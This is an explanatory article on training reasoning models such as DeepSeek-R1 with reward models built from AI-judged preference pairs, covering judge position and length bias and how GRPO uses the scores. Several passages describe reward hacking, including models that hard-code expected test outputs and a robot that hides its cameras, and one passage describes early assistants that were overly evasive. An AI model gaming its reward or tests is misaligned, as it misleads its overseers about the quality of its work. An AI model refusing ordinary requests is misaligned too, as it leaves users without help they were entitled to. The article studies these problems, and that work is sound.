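# Training Reasoning Models to Be Helpful and Harmless with AI-Generated Preference Pairs

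## Why does a reasoning model need a learned reward at all?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The chain of thought can run to thousands of words, but only the final answer is meant for the user. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) were among the first reasoning models.

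Reasoning models became good at mathematics and programming largely because a program can check their work. For most requests, this isn't possible. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good, or whether a question about medicines deserved a refusal. For such requests, developers commonly have another language model pick the better of two answers, collect many thousands of these judgments, use them to train a reward model that scores answers, and then train the reasoning model to score well. Relying on rules alone would be simpler, and DeepSeek tried that first.

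### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, but that alone does not make it an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which continued a line about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. The steps developers take next to make the model useful are collectively called post-training.

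Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of this training. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable, word by word. The model learns by imitation, so the quality of its answers depends on the quality of the examples. DeepSeek objected that, for reasoning, human-written solutions tend to leave out the reflection and double-checking that a model would benefit from learning.

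Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, because the model being trained, called the policy, writes several of its own for a prompt. Each answer receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so the policy's behavior depends heavily on what the reward measures.

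For some tasks, a rule can supply the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training this way, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a correct answer earns a positive reward and anything else earns 0. The data in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) illustrate which tasks qualify: 26,000 mathematics questions, where a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer; 17,000 programming-contest problems, where the code has to pass hidden tests; 22,000 multiple-choice science questions; and 15,000 logic puzzles. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because it found their correctness too hard to determine.

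A rule also takes little compute to apply, which matters because reinforcement learning needs so many rewards. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, which is more than five million responses and too many for any team of human raters to score.

A rule can't check whether writing or advice is good. A condolence letter has no reference answer, and two excellent ones may not share a sentence. A program can detect a refusal, but whether refusing was right depends on what the user asked for and what harm an answer could do. Open-ended requests are also common. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that they make up 56.4% of real use.

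### What R1-Zero learned from rules alone

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, without supervised fine-tuning. It used two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards because it had observed that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

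This worked very well in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students in which every answer is a number, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the most common of several sampled answers was taken as final. Both of these later scores are above the average of the human competitors. The model also began to reason at greater length, revisit its steps and try alternatives, without being shown how.

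R1-Zero was much worse to talk to. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through, which DeepSeek attributes to a base model trained mostly on those two languages. The part meant for the user gave only the result. This is to be expected, since training rewarded a correct answer in the right place and gave nothing extra for an explanation.

R1-Zero was also weak at general writing. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model, with a correction for length. It scored 53.6 on ArenaHard, which also uses a model as judge, and 46.6 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

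Not all of these faults call for a learned reward. DeepSeek dealt with language mixing by adding another rule, which rewards the policy according to the share of words in the right language. The IF-Eval result points to a weakness that rules can also address, since the test consists of checkable instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also helped considerably. When DeepSeek started again for the model that became R1, it first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and that early version already scored 50.1 on AlpacaEval.

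The next stage, in which DeepSeek returned to reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, provides better evidence. AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, but AlpacaEval rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. So a lot more training with the reward that improves mathematics left the quality of everyday answers about the same, at least as scored by these two benchmarks. Both use models as judges, so they don't directly measure what people think. DeepSeek needed a different kind of reward for writing and advice.

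Other developers divide training the same way. The Chinese company StepFun splits reinforcement learning for its model into a part with verifiable rewards and a part without, and uses a learned judge of responses for the second (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026). In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that reinforcement learning now uses so much computing power partly because developers rely heavily on language models as graders wherever no verifier exists.

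### Turning comparisons into a number

If no rule can score a letter, a person or a model has to judge it. Raters find it hard to give marks out of ten consistently, and choosing the better of two letters is easier. The basic unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which is one prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label can come from a person or from a model judge, which is a language model that developers prompt to compare or score responses in a person's place.

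The argument for having a model consult one no better than itself is that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction. They had a small model write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair, and pick the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, then compared the winners with other stories. The selected stories beat single draws even when the small model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of candidates and was larger for a model with eight billion parameters than for one with four billion. Because the judge was also a language model, this result shows that the small model's choices carry information about a stronger model's preferences. However, the team also found that after they trained a model on such comparisons, human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5%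 of the time.

Preference pairs can't serve directly as a reward because they cover a fixed set of responses, while the policy writes new ones at every training step. The usual solution is to train a reward model on the pairs. This is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Given a prompt and any response, including one that isn't in the pairs, it returns a score.

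The standard way to train it goes back to a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The idea is that each response has some underlying score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that one response beats the other:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible, which amounts to making the following loss small on average over all pairs:

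loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one −0.3. The gap is 1.5, so the model assigns the label a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of about 0.69. The reward model therefore learns mostly from pairs it ranks wrongly, and little from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

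Only the gap between the two scores appears in the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 99.7 would give the same probability and the same loss, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a reward model's raw output as an absolute measure of quality. It recommends testing whether the model ranks unseen pairs correctly, whether its probabilities are accurate, and how the trained policy behaves. Training on pairs also gives no reason to think that a response scoring 2 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1 on another. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek uses, avoids this problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt. The formula also assumes that quality lies on a single scale, and the same textbook treats the formula as an approximation to a messier process of human judgement.

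A learned score is risky because it is an estimate of what the judges would have said. The estimate is wrong in places, and reinforcement learning rewards the policy for finding those places. This is reward hacking, or earning a high reward through flaws in the reward rather than by doing what its designers wanted. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras.

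Rule-based rewards can be exploited too. The same paper mentions language models that pass software tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, which had just been trained with rule-based rewards, had a rate of 13.9%. This result covers only one model family under one protocol, but it is a reason not to assume that a "verifiable" reward is safe. DeepSeek argues that a reward from a model is more vulnerable than rules and becomes easier to exploit the longer training continues. It also says that reliable rewards for tasks like writing remain an unsolved problem.

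### From human labels to AI labels

At first, people supplied the comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke the model into doing harm and picked the more harmful one. The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and later found that they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. They trained a reward model, which they called a preference model, on the comparisons and used its score as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

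Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on comparisons for one did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. Early in the project, many policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers traced this to the data. Saying "I can't answer that" is an easy way to be harmless, and because the workers had always picked the more harmful response, the comparisons had many examples of behaviour to avoid but hardly any of a thoughtful reply to a bad request.

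In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), by an overlapping team, replaced half of the human labels with AI-generated ones. The team wrote 16 principles about harm, which they called a constitution. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses using these principles, then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model produced pairs of responses to harmful prompts. A separate model then answered a multiple-choice question about which response in each pair better fitted a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

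The researchers labeled each pair with the probability that the judging model gave to each option, rather than a plain A or B, so that the label reflected how uncertain the judge was. When they let the judge reason in writing first, it nearly always gave one option a probability close to 100%, and they got better results by clamping its probabilities to between 40 and 60%.

This gave them 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model. They named the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. It was attractive partly because they could change what the model should avoid by rewriting a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities,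 and the new models were almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the raters were told to prefer a reasoned reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, whereas the human labels behind the older models were collected when workers rewarded evasion.

Anthropic used AI feedback for harmlessness and human feedback for helpfulness. DeepSeek used AI feedback for helpfulness too. To train R1 in the general skills that R1-Zero lacked, it used DeepSeek-V3 to choose which of two answers would serve the user better.

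## How does a model judge produce the preference pairs?

For each prompt, DeepSeek-V3 compared two candidate responses four times. DeepSeek discarded the pairs for which the four verdicts showed no clear preference, and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses. This left 66,000 pairs for training a reward model.

The prompts were all non-reasoning questions, taken from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the 2025 *Nature* version of the R1 paper, lists creative writing, editing, factual questions and role-play, all in Chinese or English. It also reports 66,000 helpfulness questions, which suggests one pair per question.

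### The judging prompt

For each comparison, V3 received the user's prompt, the answers of "assistant A" and "assistant B", and a set of instructions. It had to first write its own answer to the prompt, then compare both assistants' answers with its own and correct any mistakes it found.

Next, V3 assessed whether the responses were helpful, relevant and concise. The instructions define a helpful response as one that answers the prompt correctly or carries out the request. If the prompt is ambiguous, asking the user for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing. A relevant response contains only material connected to the request, and a concise one is clear without being wordy. V3 also had to assess creativity and novelty "when needed", and to check whether a response left out important information. After explaining its assessment, it chose one of five verdicts: A is significantly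 better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

DeepSeek took this format from Arena-Hard, the benchmark on which R1-Zero did poorly. Arena built the benchmark in 2024 from 200,000 queries that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, its website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. It sorted the queries into more than 4,000 topics, had language models rate how demanding the queries were, and drew two prompts from each of 250 highly rated topics. A judge compares each model's answers to these 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4. Arena used five verdicts so that a bad loss would lower a model's score more than a narrow one.

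Most Arena-Hard prompts are well-defined technical problems, whereas DeepSeek used the format for requests such as stories and role-play. Writing an answer first may help the judge notice errors when the question is factual. But a request for a wedding toast has no correct answer, so V3 ends up comparing the responses with its own toast. DeepSeek also reports R1's score on Arena-Hard, so the judges followed much the same instructions in producing the training data and in scoring that test.

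The wording is older than Arena-Hard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a judging prompt with almost the same opening sentence, plus instructions to ignore the order and length of the responses. DeepSeek's prompt has neither instruction, though it does include one about concision. The omission may not matter much, because telling a judge to ignore order doesn't make it do so. Even with those instructions, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time on pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5.

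Zheng and colleagues also tested having the judge answer the question first. They had noticed that GPT-4 could solve simple problems and still misjudge others' solutions. For example, when asked directly for the total price of some books, it correctly answered $280. When judging answers to the same question, it listed the right three amounts, $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295 and declared the response with that wrong total correct.

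On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate conversation and was shown that solution while judging. The sample is small, but the second drop probably occurred because a judge that can already see the candidate answers often copies their mistakes into its own solution. DeepSeek's prompt has this weakness, since V3 wrote its answer with both responses in view.

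### Four votes and a threshold

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two judges from different model families sometimes reversed their verdicts on identical input, even at temperature 0, which should remove randomness from a model's output. Combining several votes on each pair gives a steadier result than using one.

DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times, randomly choosing each time which response to show as A and which as B to reduce position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. DeepSeek then averaged the four judgments and kept the pair only if the scores differed by more than 1.

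DeepSeek doesn't state how it turned the verdicts into numbers. One natural way is to pick one response, X, and score each verdict +2 if V3 finds X significantly better, +1 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if it finds the other response slightly or significantly better. Scores of +2, +1, +2 and +1 would average 1.5, so DeepSeek would keep the pair and mark X as chosen. Scores of +2, −1, +2 and −1 would average 0.5, so it would drop the pair.

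Four verdicts of "slightly better" average exactly 1, but the average must exceed 1, so DeepSeek would drop the pair even though V3 was unanimous. DeepSeek keeps a pair only if at least one verdict is "significantly better". A pair can still pass with one dissenting verdict, since +2, +2, +2 and −1 average 1.25.

If the scale instead gave +1 to the better response and −1 to the worse one for a slight preference, the difference would be 2, and unanimous slight preferences would pass easily. We therefore can't tell from the published threshold how clear a preference had to be.

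The preference pairs also depend on how often the judge gives strong verdicts. Arena compared two judges and found that Claude 3 Opus was less likely than GPT-4 Turbo to call one response significantly better. Claude 3 Opus often treated errors in code and mathematics as minor, while GPT-4 Turbo penalized the same errors heavily. With the same candidates and threshold, a lenient judge like Claude 3 Opus would produce fewer pairs, and probably a different mix.

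### What random order fixes

Suppose V3 gives X a score of +2 whenever X appears first and −1 whenever it appears second. These are the votes in the dropped example above, where X happened to appear first twice. With random order, X can appear first any number of times from zero to four, and the outcome depends on that number:

| Times X appears first | Probability | Average score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
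| 4 | 6.25% | 2.0 | kept |
| 3 | 25% | 1.25 | kept |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.5 | dropped |
| 1 | 25% | −0.25 | dropped |
| 0 | 6.25% | −1.0 | dropped |

The four orders split evenly only 37.5% of the time. In 12.5% of cases all four are the same, so the judge never gets the pair in the reverse order. DeepSeek would keep this pair about 31% of the time and drop it otherwise, even though the responses and the judge stay the same.

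More generally, let q be the judge's score for X with the effect of position removed, and let b be the bonus for appearing first, which becomes a penalty for appearing second. If X appears first k times out of four, then

average score = q + b(k − 2)/2

In the example, q is 0.5 and b is 1.5. Since k averages 2, the second term averages zero, so position bias cancels over a large dataset. It usually doesn't cancel for a single pair, and the typical error is half of b.

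DeepSeek could have removed that error without extra computation by asking for two verdicts in each order. Then k would always be 2 and the average would always be q, provided the bonus is the same size in both orders. Arena's own benchmark similarly judges every pair once in each order. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if the judge preferred it in both orders. They called random order a more aggressive alternative that can work at a large scale.

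Random order is a reasonable choice for DeepSeek's purpose. The reward model can't learn to prefer a position, because its training data doesn't show which response came first in V3's prompt. Position bias still makes some labels wrong, but with random order these errors don't consistently favor one kind of response across the dataset. If DeepSeek had always shown one model's responses first, the bias would have looked like a preference for that model's writing.

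The threshold also reduces the effect of a judge's bias toward the first response. If a judge always rated the first of two equally good responses significantly better, the average on the scale above would exceed 1 only when all four comparisons used the same order, so DeepSeek would drop seven of every eight such pairs. If the judge always rated the first one slightly better, DeepSeek would drop them all.

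Any verdicts that still depend on order are hard to find afterwards. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes that the usual way to detect them is to judge each pair in both orders. Four votes in the same order may agree perfectly and still reflect only position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined judges that score responses against a list of criteria, and found that shuffling the order was enough to improve the overall correlation with human ratings. But order still affected which response ranked first for a given prompt, with reversals in 21 to 38% of cases even for the least biased judge.

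### How strong is position bias in recent judges?

Judges differ widely in how much the order of the responses affects their choices. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, and showed every pair of responses in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 points. DeepSeek V3.2, a later relative of DeepSeek's judge, was off by 9.4 points, the third-worst result. Two judges were off by more than 10 points even though they gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated a comparison, so asking them again in the same order would not correct the error.

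This measure captures only the net bias toward one position, because errors favoring the first response cancel out errors favoring the second. Other researchers get higher numbers by counting every pair whose verdict depends on the order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges had an average error of 31% when the two responses were swapped, and the best judge had 24%.

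*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on summaries that were deliberately hard to tell apart. Four models summarized the same 200 science articles from *The Guardian* at nearly equal length, so the summaries were close to paraphrases of each other. Judges saw each pair in both orders and picked the better summary. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst. When the article came before the summaries, it chose the same position in both orders for 53% of pairs, nearly always the first. When the article came after the summaries, the rate fell to 33% and the judge favored the second summary, which was again the one next to the article.

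The researchers suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. When asked for an overall preference, V3.1 almost never declared a tie even when it had the option, and its disagreement between orders rose from 53% to 70% with the article first. The results were much better when the judge assessed the summaries one criterion at a time, wrote an analysis before choosing, and could declare a tie. V3.1's disagreement was then 18% with the article first and 13% with the article last. DeepSeek's prompt resembles this better procedure in part. It includes a tie option and requires an explanation before the verdict, but the verdict is a single overall one.

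Position bias is weaker when one response is clearly better. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used pairs for which people had already chosen a winner. They showed the winner first, then moved it to second place and counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The share was 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 25.4% for Kimi-K2 and 45.8% for Qwen3-8B. Judges with strong reasoning ability generally did better, but this offers limited reassurance about the pairs used to train R1, because V3, which labeled them, is not a reasoning model.

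The same judge can also be more biased on one task than on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a set of summaries, it strongly preferred the second response, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. We therefore can't infer from these results how biased V3 was on DeepSeek's own prompts. But the results show that DeepSeek had good reason to vary the order, and that a judge's position bias should be measured on the task at hand.

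### Matching the lengths

Judges can also favor longer responses, which is called length bias. DeepSeek countered this by keeping the lengths of chosen and rejected responses comparable across the whole dataset. If the chosen responses were usually longer, the reward model could reduce its loss just by giving long responses higher scores, and the policy would learn to be wordy.

The evidence on how much length affects judges' verdicts is mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before they controlled length. After they had the models revise the summaries to a fixed length, the summaries differed by about one word on average, and the longer one still won 57%. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote pairs so that the worse response was longer, DeepSeek-R1 lost 22.5% of its correct verdicts, far more than it lost because of the responses' position.

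Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries in Zarei and colleagues' data. The tasks and the instructions to the judges differed, so the size of the bias seems to depend on both. Rewritten responses are also a harder test than ordinary ones.

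A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, so a preference for length isn't always a bias. Arena tested this by telling GPT-3.5 Turbo either to explain things in as much detail as possible or to be chatty. Both instructions made its answers longer, but being chatty had little effect on how often it won. When told to give detail, it won over 40% of the time against a version of GPT-4, with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. The judges may therefore have been rewarding the longer answers at least partly for their content. If so, DeepSeek may have removed some pairs in which the longer response was better when it balanced lengths.

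DeepSeek's wording describes the dataset as a whole, so the responses within individual pairs could still differ greatly in length. For example, if the longer of two stories and the shorter of two factual answers were usually chosen, the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses could be identical, yet a reward model could learn to prefer long stories and short factual answers. Whether that would be a fault depends on what users want. Matching lengths within each pair would prevent it but leave fewer pairs. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it matched lengths or whether it dropped pairs to do so.

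### What the threshold throws away

The threshold on the score difference removes many of the judge's least reliable verdicts. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when it compared models of similar strength, and nearly 100% of the time when one model was much stronger. A large score difference therefore probably makes a label more trustworthy, and it makes the outcome less likely to depend on the order in which the judge sees the responses.

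But the discarded pairs are the close calls, where fine judgments of taste matter most. For example, two condolence letters might both be kind and well written, but one is slightly too formal for a friend. V3 might score the warmer letter slightly higher every time. On the scale used above, DeepSeek would drop that pair but keep one in which a letter got the name of the deceased wrong. A reward model trained on the second kind of pair learns to recognize blunders but has less opportunity to learn about tone.

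This could matter later in training, when the reward model has to rank the responses that GRPO compares. Those responses all come from the same policy, so they will often be similar in quality, like the pairs that the threshold removed from the reward model's training data. The reward model may still rank them well, because features that separate good responses from bad ones can also separate good responses from slightly better ones, but DeepSeek reports no test of this.

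Instead of discarding close calls, DeepSeek could have kept them by using the judge's probabilities as labels, as in *Constitutional AI*. But this would also keep the judge's errors on close calls, and if those errors come from something systematic, such as response length, the reward model will learn them.

### What DeepSeek does not disclose

DeepSeek published more about this step than many developers do, including the full judging prompt, but it left out several details that affect the quality of the data.

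It doesn't identify the models that wrote the candidate responses. If a strong and a weak model wrote each pair, large score differences would be common, and the reward model might learn to recognize the strong model's habits, including some unrelated to quality. If one model wrote both responses, the differences would be smaller and more informative, but fewer pairs would pass the threshold. A reward model also tends to be most reliable on text like its training data, so it may score R1's responses less reliably if the candidates don't resemble them.

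DeepSeek also doesn't report how many pairs it discarded. The threshold removed only a small part of the data if DeepSeek started with 80,000 pairs, but most of it if DeepSeek started with 500,000. In the second case, the 66,000 remaining pairs are an unusual selection and probably contain few of the prompts to which most models give similar answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports no comparison between V3's verdicts on these pairs and human raters' choices. DeepSeek used human annotators elsewhere in the project, to rewrite samples of the model's reasoning in a more natural style and to check the results. A few hundred pairs labeled by people would have shown how often V3's clear preferences matched human ones and whether the threshold improved the match.

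## How do the pairs become a reward inside the training pipeline?

DeepSeek trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs and used its scores in the last 400 steps of R1's reinforcement learning. Those steps were a small part of the training, but R1's scores on general helpfulness benchmarks rose sharply during the stage that included them.

### The helpfulness reward model

The reward model has the same architecture as R1, plus a "reward head" that outputs a single number. DeepSeek trained it with the pairwise loss on batches of 256 pairs, using a learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters) of 6 × 10⁻⁶. Training took one pass through the data, or about 258 updates. According to Lambert, a single pass is most common because it avoids overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones.

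DeepSeek trained the reward model on examples of up to 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words) but set no length limit when using it. R1 could write up to 32,768 tokens per response during reinforcement learning, so some responses were much longer than anything in the reward model's training data. This probably mattered little for helpfulness, because DeepSeek scored only the final answer for helpfulness, not the chain of thought, and few final answers are longer than 8,192 tokens.

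One detail in *DeepSeek-R1* is confusing. Its formula for the helpfulness reward has two responses as input:

Reward_helpful = RM_helpful(Response_A, Response_B)

But a reward head that outputs one number scores one response, and reinforcement learning needs a separate reward for each response. The formula most likely describes the reward model's training, when the same model scores both responses and the loss compares the two scores.

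DeepSeek could have skipped the reward model and asked V3 to judge the policy's responses directly, but this would have been much slower. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, which would take 480 comparisons at four votes each, and V3 writes its own answer and an explanation for each comparison. The reward model only processes each of the 16 responses once.

### The four stages of R1's training

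DeepSeek built R1 in four stages and saved a version of the model after each one. The first three versions are called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and the last is R1.

The first stage used what DeepSeek calls cold-start data. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each of several thousand reasoning problems, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers. DeepSeek then used V3 to improve the wording of the reasoning and the final answers. It fine-tuned the base model on this data to produce Dev1. To produce Dev2, it trained Dev1 using reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and a reward for keeping to one language.

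In the third stage, DeepSeek sampled new solutions from the model and again kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule couldn't check a solution, V3 compared it with a reference answer. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translating and answering factual questions, some of them reused from V3's training data. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives the exact total as 804,745.

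DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on this mixture to make Dev3, instead of continuing from Dev2. The earlier reinforcement learning therefore affected Dev3 only through the examples in the mixture. The fourth stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, which started from Dev3 and used the preference pairs for the first time.

### The reward in the last stage

The last stage mixed reasoning problems with general requests. DeepSeek writes the reward for a batch of this data as a sum:

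Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language

The reasoning term is R1-Zero's rule-based reward for correct answers in the right format. The general term is a reward model's score plus a format reward. The language term is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language.

A response gets either a reasoning reward, if the prompt is a mathematics problem, for example, or a general reward, if the prompt is a request for a letter, but never both. The general prompts are split into two datasets, with 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness, and only the matching reward model scores the responses. A response to a helpfulness prompt therefore gets no safety score, even if it is risky. The safety reward model was trained on single responses labeled safe or unsafe, not on pairs.

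DeepSeek's formula adds the terms without weights, so their relative influence depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary. The language term always lies between 0 and 1, but a reward model's scores have no fixed range. A few words in the wrong language make almost no difference to the ranking if the scores for one prompt run from 1 to 4, but they can decide which response does best if the scores run from 1.0 to 1.1.

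DeepSeek included general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. It kept most settings from the first round of reinforcement learning, which used 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. At 32 prompts per step, 400 steps would cover at most 12,800 of the 78,000 general prompts, or about 16%, and fewer if reasoning problems still filled part of each batch.

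DeepSeek changed one setting, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text at this stage. The lower temperature also tends to make the 16 responses to a prompt more alike.

### How GRPO uses the scores

A reward model's score is meaningful only by comparison, so reinforcement learning compares it with an expected reward. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the expected reward. This value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

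*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and GRPO uses their average reward as the expected reward, so it doesn't need a value model. GRPO was designed to work with learned rewards. In DeepSeekMath's main experiment, a reward model scored 64 solutions to each mathematics question. DeepSeek later applied GRPO to writing and role-play too (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

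GRPO calculates an advantage for each response i in the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four responses receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1, so the differences from it are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The average of their squares is 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely, while the zero advantages of the middle two neither raise nor lower their probabilities.

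Every token in a response, including the chain of thought, gets the same advantage. So the update also reinforces the reasoning that came before a highly scored answer, even though the helpfulness reward model never receives that reasoning.

DeepSeek generated responses in batches of 8,192 and used each batch for 16 steps, so if it kept this setting, the last 400 steps drew on 25 batches. The policy changes while it trains on a batch, so GRPO stops reinforcing text once it becomes more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was when the batch began. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning, so the limit applied only after the text's probability had increased elevenfold. DeepSeek found that lower values blocked learning from many tokens, while higher values could make training unstable.

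### When the responses are nearly equal

Now suppose the four rewards are 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99. The differences are a hundred times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are again about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO updates the policy just as strongly as before, even though the reward model gave the responses almost the same score.

This rescaling is useful because a reward model's scores have no natural unit, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the unit from affecting the size of the update. But the scores contain errors, and when the responses are close in quality, the errors can be larger than the real differences.

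For example, suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true quality of the responses in one group has a standard deviation of 1, errors account for about 8% of the variance in that group's scores. If true quality in another group has a standard deviation of only 0.1, they account for 90%. GRPO gives both groups equal influence over the policy, even though it mostly reinforces errors in the second.

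When all 16 solutions to a mathematics problem are correct, a rule-based accuracy reward gives them the same score, so it does not push the policy toward any one of them over the others. A reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, so nearly every group leads to a full-sized update.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, using a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the trained model's AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 48.7 to 52.6, and its score on creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. The division made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were 0 or 1. Removing it also changes the overall size of the updates, which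 may explain part of the gain.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) supports the same point with a proof. For a given level of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards within the group, so halving the variance doubles this minimum.

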